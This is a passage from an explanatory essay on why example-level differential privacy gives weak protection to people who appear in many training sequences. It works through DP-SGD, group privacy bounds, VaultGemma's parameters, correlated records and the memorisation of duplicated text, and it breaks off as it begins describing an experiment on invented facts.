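# Why example-level differential privacy does little for frequently discussed individuals

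## What differential privacy promises, and what counts as one unit of data

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the probabilities of the possible results of a computation on sensitive data barely change when someone adds, removes or replaces one unit of the data. Computations that satisfy it include deliberate randomness. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006 for databases, such as patient records from which a hospital wants to release statistics without exposing any patient. The US Census Bureau and some companies that train machine-learning models on personal data have since adopted it.

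The definition suits language models less well than hospital tables. The unit in a language model's guarantee is usually one training sequence, a stretch of text perhaps a page or two long, and a well-known politician appears in thousands of them. The guarantee limits what any single sequence can contribute to the model, but puts very little limit on what thousands of them contribute together.

### The inequality

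Write M for the randomised computation, and D and D′ for two datasets that are identical except for one unit. The literature calls such a pair *neighbouring* datasets. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be "the published count is above 100" or "the trained model completes this sentence with that diagnosis". The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing the unit can neither raise nor lower any probability by much.

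Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean stronger protection. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output would carry no information about the data. Analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics and relax it to 10 or less for deep learning, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023). δ is an allowance for outputs that break the e^ε bound. In the worst case, the computation has a probability δ of producing an output that could only occur if a particular record was present. In a dataset of n records, this would expose about δn people on average, so the recommended δ is far below 1/n.

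ε is easiest to understand through betting odds. Suppose an observer knows every record except one and wonders whether that one was included. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the inequality. Under *pure* DP, where δ = 0, that ratio cannot exceed e^ε, which limits how far the odds can move. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) lists this result among several similar ones.

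At ε = 1, an observer's odds can rise by a factor of at most about 2.7. An observer who started at even odds can end up at most 73% sure, and one who started at 1 in 1,000 can reach about 1 in 370. At ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, which can turn even odds into 88%. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, and even odds can become near-certainty. These limits apply to an attacker who already has all the other data. Real attackers usually do much worse, but the guarantee itself provides only these limits.

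The same limit applies to any yes-or-no test for the record's presence. The error bounds in *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) imply that a test with equal false positive and false negative rates must be wrong at least 27% of the time when ε = 1 and δ = 0. When δ is positive, the cap on the odds can occasionally fail. For two stricter variants of DP, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) derives pairs of ε and δ for which the observer's beliefs shift by a factor of e^ε or more with probability at most δ.

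### A noisy count

Exact statistics can reveal private facts about a person even when each statistic looks harmless. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes two queries to a medical database, one counting the people who have the sickle cell trait and the other counting the people *not named X* who have it. The difference between the two answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

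Suppose the true count is 120 with Mr. X's row and 119 without it. Adding or removing one row can change a count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the query's *sensitivity*. The hospital can get ε = 1 by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1. The density of this distribution peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for each unit of distance from zero.

Suppose the hospital publishes 120.4. The noise was 0.4 if Mr. X is in the data and 1.4 if he is not. Noise of 1.4 is less likely than noise of 0.4 by a factor of exactly e, so the observer's odds that Mr. X is in the count are multiplied by e, about 2.7. If the hospital had published 117, the odds would have fallen by the same factor, and if it had published 119.5, they would not have changed. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is small relative to a count of 120.

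Answering more queries about the same data weakens the guarantee. If the hospital answers both of the queries above with fresh noise, their ε values add up, so the two answers together satisfy DP only with ε = 2. Further work on the published answers cannot weaken the guarantee, provided that it does not use the raw data again. A guarantee on a language model's trained parameters therefore extends to every reply the model generates from them.

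### What follows from everyone else's data

DP does not stop people from learning things about Mr. X. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains why with a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen just the same if she had stayed out of the study, because the finding came from thousands of other smokers. Dwork counts this as a harm from the study's conclusion and not from Mary's participation, and DP aims to rule out only the second kind. (The finding may also help Mary, who joins a programme to stop smoking.)

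Differential privacy (DP) allows an adversary to learn things about a person that could be learned without that person's data. This choice about what privacy means is hard to avoid, since a definition that forbade such learning would forbid medical research. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) formally defines a breach as an adversary drawing different conclusions about a person depending on whether that person's data was included, and proves that ruling this out is essentially equivalent to DP. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) bases its method for choosing ε on the same comparison, dividing the odds of learning a sensitive fact with the person in the dataset by the odds with the person left out.

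The parable relies on Dwork's explicit assumption that each row holds a different individual's data, so removing Mary's row leaves only data about other people. This assumption is often false for a collection of text, where several documents can discuss the same person.

### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the model's parameters so that its errors on the batch shrink, and makes a small change in that direction. DP-SGD does the same with a few additions. One step goes like this:

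1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the N training records independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. For each record in the batch, compute its gradient: a list with one number per parameter, showing how the error on that record would respond to a small change in the parameter.
3. Clip. If the gradient's length exceeds a fixed threshold C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
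4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by L and move the parameters a small step against the result.

Clipping matters because the network itself doesn't limit the size of a gradient, so one unusual record could otherwise have a large effect on the whole model. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. C is therefore the sensitivity, as 1 was for the hospital's count, and the noise multiplier σ sets the noise in proportion to it. None of the five steps depends on who wrote a record or whom it describes.

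The random draw strengthens the guarantee. A given record is left out of most steps, and an observer who cannot see the draws does not know which ones, so each step reveals less about the record than it would if the record were always included. If a step satisfies DP with some ε on its own batch, Zhang gives the reduced ε as ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1 and a 1% chance of selection (q = 0.01), this is about 0.017. The reduction depends on drawing records independently of their content, so it would not apply if the trainer picked the most relevant ones.

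Training takes thousands of steps, and the privacy loss accumulates across them. Much of the progress in Abadi and colleagues' paper came from bounding the total more tightly. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method guarantees ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

Google has since used the method to pretrain a whole language model. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on the one-billion-parameter model of that name, describes 100,000 training steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is strong by the standards of deep learning. It applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that the model reads.

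### Record, contributor, subject

The inequality leaves open what two neighbouring datasets may differ in. Whoever applies DP has to decide, and the decision fixes the *privacy unit*. Take six short news articles from one town, each the length of a single training record:

| Article | Written by | About |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mayor presents the budget | Lena | the mayor |
| 2. Mayor has heart surgery | Lena | the mayor |
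| 3. Bakery closes after forty years | Lena | the baker |
| 4. Vote postponed while mayor recovers from heart surgery | Tom | the mayor, the council leader |
| 5. Goalkeeper retires | Tom | the goalkeeper |
| 6. Opinion piece on bus fares | the mayor | the bus company's director |

If the unit is one record, a neighbour of this dataset is the same list with one article removed or added. Researchers call the resulting guarantee example-level DP, or sequence-level DP when the records are token sequences. Removing article 2 leaves articles 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model trained on those five can still learn about the mayor's surgery from Tom's piece, so the guarantee permits a model trained on all six to learn about it too.

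If the unit is one contributor, meaning the person who wrote or supplied the records, neighbouring datasets differ by all of one contributor's records. This is called user-level DP because the technical literature calls contributors "users". Removing Lena's articles leaves 4, 5 and 6, and removing Tom's leaves 1, 2, 3 and 6. In both cases, the remaining articles still mention the surgery. The mayor is also a contributor, but removing the mayor's contributions removes only the piece on bus fares.

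Under subject-level DP, the unit is everything about one person, whoever wrote it. Removing the mayor as a subject leaves articles 3, 5 and 6. This is the only choice of unit for which the comparison involves a dataset with no trace of the surgery, so it is the only one for which a small ε directly limits how much the model can reveal about it. Subject units can overlap, as article 4 also belongs to the council leader. Assigning articles to subjects also takes judgement, since an opinion piece by the mayor might well count as being about the mayor. Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues (2024) note in *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* that what counts as one person's data can depend on the application.

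Only one article mentions the baker, so removing that record gives the same dataset as removing everything about the baker, and example-level DP protects the baker as well as Dwork's definition protected Mary. The mayor appears in articles 1, 2 and 4, so removing one record leaves the other two in the dataset. When example-level DP limits what the model reveals about article 2, articles 1 and 4 count as "the rest of the data", and whatever the model learns from them is treated like the finding that smoking causes cancer. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion about a collection of emails, where example-level DP protects the text of one email but guarantees little about facts that recur across many of a person's messages, such as religion or politics.

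A record need not be a whole article. VaultGemma's training pipeline packs text into sequences of fixed length, so one sequence can hold several short documents and a long document can spread over several sequences. The pipeline also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the repeated sequences as separate units. Cutting text more finely makes a given ε easier to reach, because the dataset then has more units, each with less in it, but the same ε then gives weaker protection. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, using the example of splitting Wikipedia articles into paragraphs. They add that most papers on generating private synthetic text never discuss the unit, which suggests that those papers protect single examples.

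Records are the convenient unit because a training pipeline already has them. Using contributors as the unit requires knowing who wrote what, and Zhang notes that encyclopedic collections have no contributors to count. Using subjects requires knowing whom every passage is about, but *PIMENTO* (2026), which proposes a system for private queries, observes that information about one person in raw text may be scattered across sentences and documents.

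Even where the labels exist, the number of records per person varies widely. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped emails from the Enron Corporation by sender and found a median of 2 training records per sender, though one sender had 5,049. Example-level privacy gives each record the same guarantee, but the sender with 5,049 records gets far weaker protection as a person than a sender with two.

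The mayor of a large city could easily appear in ten thousand records, most of them written by other people. If one were removed, thousands of others would still report the mayor's surgery, the budget and the vote. The guarantee for a single record does imply a weaker one for any group of records (called *group privacy*), so the mayor formally has some protection, but it may mean little when the group is that large.

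## How the guarantee weakens as records about a person accumulate

Group privacy is the only formal protection that example-level DP gives someone who appears in many records, and it weakens quickly as the number of records grows. With the ε and δ that Google published for VaultGemma, the standard formula gives no guarantee for a group of 13 records. That formula greatly overstates the privacy loss in sampled training. Researchers have found better formulas, but even those leave very little protection for a person who appears in hundreds of similar records.

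### Removing one record at a time

Take the six newspaper articles again, three of which are about the mayor. Let D₀ be the full set. Removing article 1 gives D₁, removing article 2 as well gives D₂, and removing article 4 gives D₃, which has no trace of the mayor as a subject. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the one-record inequality applies at every step:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

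Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(3ε) · Pr[M(D₃) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε))δ

The second line comes from applying the inequality for D₁ and D₂ inside the first line, and the third line repeats the move. The ε values simply add up. The δ values grow faster, because each new one enters inside a bracket that e^ε already multiplies. For k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes

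δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

the form that appears in Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*. Many papers use k · e^(kε) · δ instead, which is simpler and somewhat larger.

The real loss can be as large as this chain of inequalities allows, as a noisy count shows. Suppose the hospital's table has one row per visit instead of one per patient, and Mr. X, who has the sickle cell trait, has come five times. The number of visits by people with the trait is 120 with his rows and 115 without them. The hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives each row ε = 1, and publishes 120.4. The noise was 0.4 if his rows are in the table and 5.4 if they are not. The second value is less likely by a factor of e⁵, about 148, which is the largest factor that kε = 5 allows. An observer who started at even odds is now 99.3% sure that Mr. X is a patient.

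The count reaches the bound because all five rows change it in the same direction. Rows that changed it in different directions would partly cancel out. Gradients in DP-SGD also add up or partly cancel depending on their directions, which greatly affects how well the method protects a group.

### Gaussian and Rényi versions

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and a single pair of ε and δ describes the resulting privacy imprecisely. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses one number, μ, instead. A computation meets its definition for a given μ if telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The paper treats μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, a test for whether a record was in the data can have false positive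 and false negative rates of about 7% each, and at μ = 6, about 0.1% each.

For a group of k records, μ becomes kμ. Removing five rows from a noisy count moves the centre of the bell curve five times as far as removing one, while the noise stays the same. The growth is linear, but the protection still weakens quickly. If one record has μ = 0.5, six records have μ = 3 and twelve have μ = 6. The paper proves that its general rule for groups, of which this is a special case, cannot be improved without knowing more about the computation.

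Most accounting software for DP-SGD has instead used *Rényi* DP, which grew out of the method of Abadi and colleagues. Rényi DP takes the ratio between the probabilities of an output with and without the record, and limits the average of that ratio raised to a power that depends on a chosen number α. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs where the ratio is extreme. The limit, τ, is the privacy bound at order α, and bounds at the same order can be added over training steps.

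The generic group conversion that Jiang and colleagues describe turns a Rényi divergence bound of τ at order α into a bound of 3^c · τ at order α/2^c for a group of 2^c records. For eight records (c = 3), a bound of τ at order 16 becomes a bound of 27τ at order 2. Group sizes are rounded up to a power of two, so nine records count as sixteen. The starting order must be at least 2^(c+1). Common libraries track orders up to about 100, so with those orders the conversion cannot be applied to groups of more than 32 records.

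The conversion is also loose. For plain Gaussian noise, the exact privacy loss for eight records is 64 times the loss for one at any given order, but the conversion gives a bound of 216 times.

### VaultGemma's numbers, stretched over a group

Under the generic formula, the one-sequence guarantee in *VaultGemma* (ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) becomes ε = 10 and δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for five sequences. Ten get ε = 20 and δ of about 0.008, and at twelve δ has climbed to 0.46. At thirteen it is 3.4. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality then holds for any computation whatsoever, including one that publishes the training data. (The simpler formula reaches this point at eleven.)

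In practice, ε makes the generic guarantee useless well before δ does. Suppose an attacker tests whether a group of records was in the training data, and the test wrongly reports absent records as present 1% of the time. With ε = 2, the test can detect a single record at most 7.4% of the time. The limit rises to 55% for two records and 99.8% for three, so at three records the guarantee puts almost no limit on what the attacker can find out.

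The guarantee weakens even for people who are not famous. With VaultGemma's numbers, the median Enron sender, who had 2 training records, would have a person-level guarantee of ε = 4, and the sender with 5,049 records would have no meaningful guarantee.

### Why sampled training does better

The generic formula uses only ε and δ, so it must hold for the worst computation with those values. In that worst case, all k records can have their full effect at once, as the five hospital visits do. This almost never happens in DP-SGD, because each training step uses a random batch.

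VaultGemma's training mixture had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences if that is the total after packing. Each batch has about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence has a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch and appears about four times over the 100,000-step run. For a group of 100 sequences, the average batch contains 0.004 sequences from the group, and the expected number of batches containing two or more is below one for the entire run.

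In *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) analyse the sampling and the group together, so their bound reflects how rarely a large part of the group lands in the same batch. The usual procedure first works out how much sampling protects one record and then scales that result up to a group.

In DP-SGD, if each record enters a batch independently with probability q, the number of the group's k records in that batch follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, each of those records moves the sum of gradients by the clipping length C in the same direction. The observer therefore has to tell pure noise from noise shifted by a random number of clipping lengths, usually zero. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) computes numerically how distinguishable these two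 cases become after thousands of steps.

Ganesh's test used 2,000 steps, 1% sampling, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A Google privacy library that used the generic conversion returned ε = ∞ for groups of nine or more records. To get δ = 10⁻⁶ for the group, the conversion needs a far smaller δ for each record, and the software could not handle numbers that small. Ganesh's method gave a finite ε for nine records, close to nine times the one-record value. Its ε grew almost linearly with group size, even at values around 50, while the generic conversion's ε grew exponentially.

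No analysis can improve on Ganesh's numbers without further assumptions, because he gives a training problem that reaches them. In that problem, every record in the group has the same gradient at every step, and all other records have a gradient of zero. The result assumes that the observer sees the model after every step. Someone who downloads only the finished model sees less, but Ganesh conjectures that for models like neural networks this makes little or no difference in the worst case.

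In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) apply the same calculation to protecting everything one contributor wrote. They find that ε grows almost linearly for groups of up to ten records, in settings where the generic bound grows exponentially or fails. This reduces the noise needed in practice. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier methods added orders of magnitude more noise than the guarantee required.

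Jiang and colleagues get a similar improvement with Rényi accounting. For a group of m records, their bound reduces the necessary noise by a factor that grows roughly as m^0.58. Ignoring constant factors, that would be about 11 for 64 records. In their experiments, the noise typically fell by more than a factor of ten.

These results correct the formula, but they don't make group privacy strong. If ε for one record is 2 and growth is linear, fifty records have ε = 100, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, too large a bound to give any practical protection. The better analyses matter most for groups of a few records to a few dozen.

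### A rough estimate for VaultGemma

Google's report gives no group figures for VaultGemma, but it gives the training settings, and these are enough for a back-of-the-envelope estimate. When training has very many steps and each reveals very little, the total evidence about a record behaves like the Gaussian test described above. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives the approximation

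μ ≈ (B/n) · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where B is the batch size, n the number of records, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. With B = 517,989, n = 12.7 billion, T = 100,000 and σ = 0.614, μ is about 0.047 for one sequence. For k sequences whose gradients all point the same way, it is about 0.047k.

The table compares this estimate with the generic formula. "Detection" means how often a test with a 1% false-alarm rate correctly finds that the group was in the training data.

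| Sequences in the group | Generic ε | Generic δ | Detection the generic formula permits | Estimated detection, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | almost 100% | 3% |
| 20 | 40 | above 1 | 100% | 8% |
| 50 | 100 | above 1 | 100% | about half |
| 100 | 200 | above 1 | 100% | 97–99% |

A single sequence is therefore hidden much better than ε = 2 suggests. For most outcomes of training, its presence changes an observer's odds by only about 5%. The published ε is much larger because it must cover all but about one outcome in ten billion, including the rare runs in which the noise lines up with the sequence's gradient. The generic formula in effect allows for such alignment with every sequence in the group at once.

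Protection then breaks down somewhere between 20 and 100 sequences, with no sharp threshold. A public figure appears on far more pages than that.

The approximation behind these percentages is exact only in a limit where the number of steps grows and the sampling rate shrinks correspondingly. Van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, confirm that limit but warn that no simple formula shows how close a given training run comes to it. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) describes the correction terms, including an error in the spread of the evidence that is small when sampling is rare. Because VaultGemma has a low noise multiplier, a few steps provide, by chance, an unusually large share of the evidence. This hardly changes the figure for 20 sequences. For 100, the formula gives 99%, while a closer hand calculation that allows for the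 uneven steps gives about 97%. The approximation would be useless for estimating δ, which depends entirely on very rare outcomes.

The size of the dataset is uncertain too. A total of about 10 billion sequences would fit the published δ somewhat better than 12.7 billion. In that case μ would be about 0.06, and the test would detect 20 sequences about 13% of the time instead of 8%. The estimate also ignores that VaultGemma's pipeline trims oversized batches.

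The test is a worst case, since the attacker knows all the other training data, sees the model after every step and knows which direction to look in. More importantly, the group's gradients are all parallel and of full length. A hundred copies of one press release come close to this, because identical text has identical gradients at the same point in training. Articles about unrelated episodes in the mayor's life may have gradients that are less aligned. If the gradients of a hundred such articles were all at right angles, μ would grow with the square root of k, and the hundred sequences would be about as detectable as ten parallel ones, at 3%.

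Real records about one person fall between these cases because they share only some of their content. Suppose that only a tenth of the length of each clipped gradient points in a direction that all the records share. The noise is then in effect ten times larger for that shared part, and the formula gives μ of about 0.002 per record. About 2,200 such records would be as detectable as 100 parallel ones. Someone with a few hundred records would be much better protected, but for ten thousand records μ would still be about 21, and the test would practically never fail.

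### Two models with the same ε and δ

Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd* that two training runs with the same ε and δ for one record can protect groups of records very differently, depending on the sampling rate and the noise.

For example, a computation could use every record and add Gaussian noise once, with just enough noise to match VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The conversion formula in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives it a μ of about 0.33 per record, seven times the estimate for VaultGemma. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, a test would detect ten parallel records about 84% of the time, compared with about 3% for VaultGemma. It would detect twenty almost every time, compared with 8% for VaultGemma.

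A reader who sees only ε and δ cannot tell these cases apart. This hardly matters for people who appear once, since the guarantee covers them in both cases. To show how well everyone else is protected, a developer would need to publish either the training settings, as Google did, or the values of ε for a range of group sizes.

### How many records is a lot?

In a dataset of 12.7 billion sequences, 100 sequences are one in 127 million. A name that appeared in one of every million sequences would be in about 12,700. Google has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot count how many sequences name any particular person. But the estimated threshold is such a small share of the dataset that many people who are far from famous probably reach it, such as local officials, academics and athletes with long competition records. This is only a guess about counts, and the hundred sequences that name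 a person may not all repeat the same thing.

Copies can increase the number of records about a person even if that person is not well known. When forty websites carry the same agency story about a court case, the defendant is in at least forty records, even if no one else wrote about them. VaultGemma's pipeline sampled some documents up to seven times, so even a single web page can become seven identical records. The generic formula gives ε = 14 for those seven records, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a million. By the rough estimate, however, a worst-case test would detect them only about 2% of the time.

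### Records about a person and records that carry a fact

So far k has stood for the number of records about a person, but the protection for a particular secret usually depends on how many records contain that secret. Suppose the mayor appears in 10,000 sequences and only one contains the mayor's home address. Removing that sequence gives a neighbouring dataset that still mentions the mayor 9,999 times but never includes the address, so the address gets the full one-record protection. If a model trained without the address would produce it once in 10,000 attempts, the model trained on the full dataset can produce it at most about 7.4 times in 10,000, plus the negligible δ.

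Google makes the same distinction in its announcement of *VaultGemma*. It says the model "essentially does not know that fact" if the fact occurs in a single sequence, but will generally be able to provide relevant information that many sequences contain.

The guarantee for a fact therefore depends on that fact's own k, the number of records one would have to remove before the data no longer revealed it. This number can vary widely between facts about the same person. For a mayor, k can be one for the home address, perhaps forty for a hospital stay that the local press covered, and several thousand for the office itself. Example-level DP protects the address well, the office not at all, and the hospital stay to some uncertain degree in between.

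Counting only the records that state a fact outright can underestimate how many help reveal it. One article might mention that the mayor lives opposite a certain school, and another might describe the house. Neither contains the address, but together they could narrow it down to a few houses, and a model trained without the one sequence that states the address could still draw on both. Google's wording allows for this by referring to information relevant to a fact, not only to statements of it. There is no obvious way to count such clues in a collection of billions of sequences.

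How often a fact is repeated is a poor measure of whether it ought to be private, though the two are related. Facts about a mayor that appear on thousands of pages are mostly public business, while those on only one page are more likely to be private. But when a leaked medical file goes viral, its contents lose their protection because so many people copied them, and a widespread false rumour gets no protection either. Conversely, if one small newspaper reports that the mayor owns shares in a company bidding for a city contract, DP hides that fact as thoroughly as it hides the address.

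### The argument over correlated records

Records about the same person tend to agree because they come from the same events. In 2011 the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala based a general objection to DP on this kind of correlation. They argued that no method can provide both privacy and useful answers without some assumptions about where the data came from, although DP's supporters often presented the definition as protecting people no matter how the data came about. Kifer and Machanavajjhala said that when records depend on one another, an attacker may learn far more about a person than a small ε seems to allow.

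Suppose ten people share a house, and a contagious disease has infected either all of them or none. A health office counts the infected people at the address, adds Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives each person's row ε = 1, and publishes the result, 9.3. The noise was −0.7 if the household is infected and 9.3 if it is not, and −0.7 is about 5,400 times as likely. An observer can be almost sure that any given resident is infected, although ε = 1 seemed to limit the change in the odds to a factor of 2.7.

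Michael Carl Tschantz, Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta answered this kind of objection in 2020 by reading DP as a statement about causes. On their reading, DP limits how much the output changes if someone alters one record while the others stay the same. Changing one resident's row would move the true count from 10 to 9, and the noise hides a difference of 1 quite well, however strongly the rows depend on one another. The observer learned about the resident from the nine other rows, just as Mary's insurer learned about her risk from other smokers. The rows need to be independent only if one reads ε as a limit on everything an observer can infer about a person.

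The two positions are mathematically compatible, but they differ over what people should expect from a privacy guarantee. For the household, the causal reading is quite persuasive. The other nine rows belong to other people, who might have their own reasons for taking part in the count, and a guarantee to one resident can hardly require the health office to ignore those rows.

The causal reading is much less persuasive for the mayor. The ten thousand records about the mayor are correlated in the same way as the household's rows, but all of them concern the person who wants protection. Altering one article would barely change the model, but that does little for the mayor while the other articles remain. The causal reading becomes valuable to the mayor only under subject-level DP.

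Group privacy partly connects the two readings. If a fact about someone is correlated with at most k records and independent of all the rest, then under pure DP an observer's odds about the fact can change by at most a factor of e^(kε). For the household this is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is above the factor of 5,400 in the example. The bound is hard to apply to text because it is hard to find a k beyond which the remaining records are independent. After the mayor's heart surgery, the council minutes record an absence, a school reports that someone else opened its new gym, and a columnist wonders who will stand in the next election. The surgery made each of these texts slightly more likely to be written, even though none of them mentions it.

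## Why repeated information survives the noise

Without a formal guarantee for a large group of records, a trained model may or may not reveal what they contain, depending on what it learns from them. Repeated information can survive DP-SGD because the method limits each record's influence separately and adds the same amount of noise no matter how many records agree. Whether it survives in practice depends on the scale of training. In one small experiment, the noise wiped out facts that made up a tenth of the data, yet VaultGemma can complete some widely copied passages word for word.

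### Adding up the gradients

Suppose VaultGemma's training data contained forty sequences about the mayor's heart surgery. Each time one of them appears in a batch, its gradient makes the model slightly more likely to connect the mayor with surgery. Clipping limits the length of each sequence's gradient to C. The noise in any single direction stays at about 0.61C, however many of these sequences the batch contains.

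A given sequence lands in a batch about four times during the run, so its gradients add up to at most about 4C. The noise accumulates too, but it partly cancels out because it is random. After 100,000 steps, its typical size in one direction is 0.61C times the square root of 100,000, or about 194C, which is far larger than a single sequence's contribution. Forty sequences whose gradients all point in the same direction can add up to 163C, nearly as much as the noise. Five thousand such sequences, a plausible number for the mayor's job title, can add up to about a hundred times the noise.

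The break-even point is about 48 sequences, within the range of 20 to 100 where the worst-case test in the previous section began to detect a group. This figure also assumes parallel, full-length gradients, and it rises to about 480 if the records share only a tenth of their gradients' length. The gradients also shrink as the model learns the fact, because its prediction error falls.

Clipping makes repetition more important than in ordinary training because a single unusual record can no longer have an outsized effect. A fact gains weight mainly by appearing in more records. Where records conflict, their effects partly cancel out. If half of the forty stories put the surgery in March and half in May, all forty strengthen the link between the mayor and surgery, but the two halves push the model toward different months.

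The discussion so far covers noise in one direction, but DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. With a billion parameters, the total length of VaultGemma's noise at each step is about 19,000C. Most of that noise has little effect on what the model learns about the mayor, but it disrupts everything else the model learns, and a model that can't produce coherent sentences can't reveal the surgery. Large batches solve this problem. The gradients of 518,000 sequences can add up to as much as 518,000C if they point in the same direction, so the model can still learn patterns that many sequences share.

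Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* describes this using a "noise-batch ratio", the amount of noise relative to the batch size. Its researchers assumed that learning depends mostly on this ratio, and found that private training calls for much larger batches and a much smaller model than ordinary training. For a given noise multiplier, doubling the batch size doubles the expected number of records in the batch that mention the mayor's surgery without changing the amount of noise, although the privacy accounting may then require somewhat more. The larger batches that make private training useful therefore also strengthen the signal from information about one person that appears in many records.

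### Copies and near-copies

Researchers had linked repetition to memorisation in ordinary training well before Google built VaultGemma. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes work by Katherine Lee and colleagues, who found that a small share of web text appears very many times, while most text has few copies or none. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, reports their finding that exact duplicates made up 6.7% of C4, a collection of web text, and 18.6% of RealNews, a collection of news articles. They also found that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation to about a tenth of its previous level.

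Removing duplicates works less well for the most common texts. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with and without its duplicates. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained without exact duplicates had memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on all the data. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, removing duplicates did not help. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some duplicates, partly because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined in several ways.

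Such filters miss near-copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and hid ten versions of each passage in a different public-domain book. They then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, without DP, and tested whether its errors on a passage showed that the passage had been in the training data.

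The test's score is how often it ranked a passage from the training data as more familiar than a new one, so random guessing would score 0.5. One copy of a passage gave a score of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was still 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, about a third of the passage, it was 0.68. Plausible replacement words led to more memorisation than random ones.

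Common filters look for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so a copy of a 100-token passage with four evenly spaced changes gets past them. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined in the Pile, a public collection of training text, also had at least one near-copy with up to four tokens changed. For 10% of them, near-copies were as numerous as exact copies. Counting only exact duplicates can therefore greatly underestimate k, the number of records that carry the same information.

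News stories about the mayor's surgery may differ much more than these passages did. Two stories might share only the mayor's name, the hospital and the word "surgery". The experiment did not test such loose retellings, but its results suggest that overlapping fragments add up even when the surrounding text differs. A filter strict enough to remove every retelling would also remove much of the news.

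### Invented facts in small private models

None of these experiments used private training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured directly how many times a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it despite the noise. They made up facts about fictional places, such as the capital of "Zephyria", so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Five facts appeared once in each pass through the data (an *epoch*), and other groups of five appeared 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 times.

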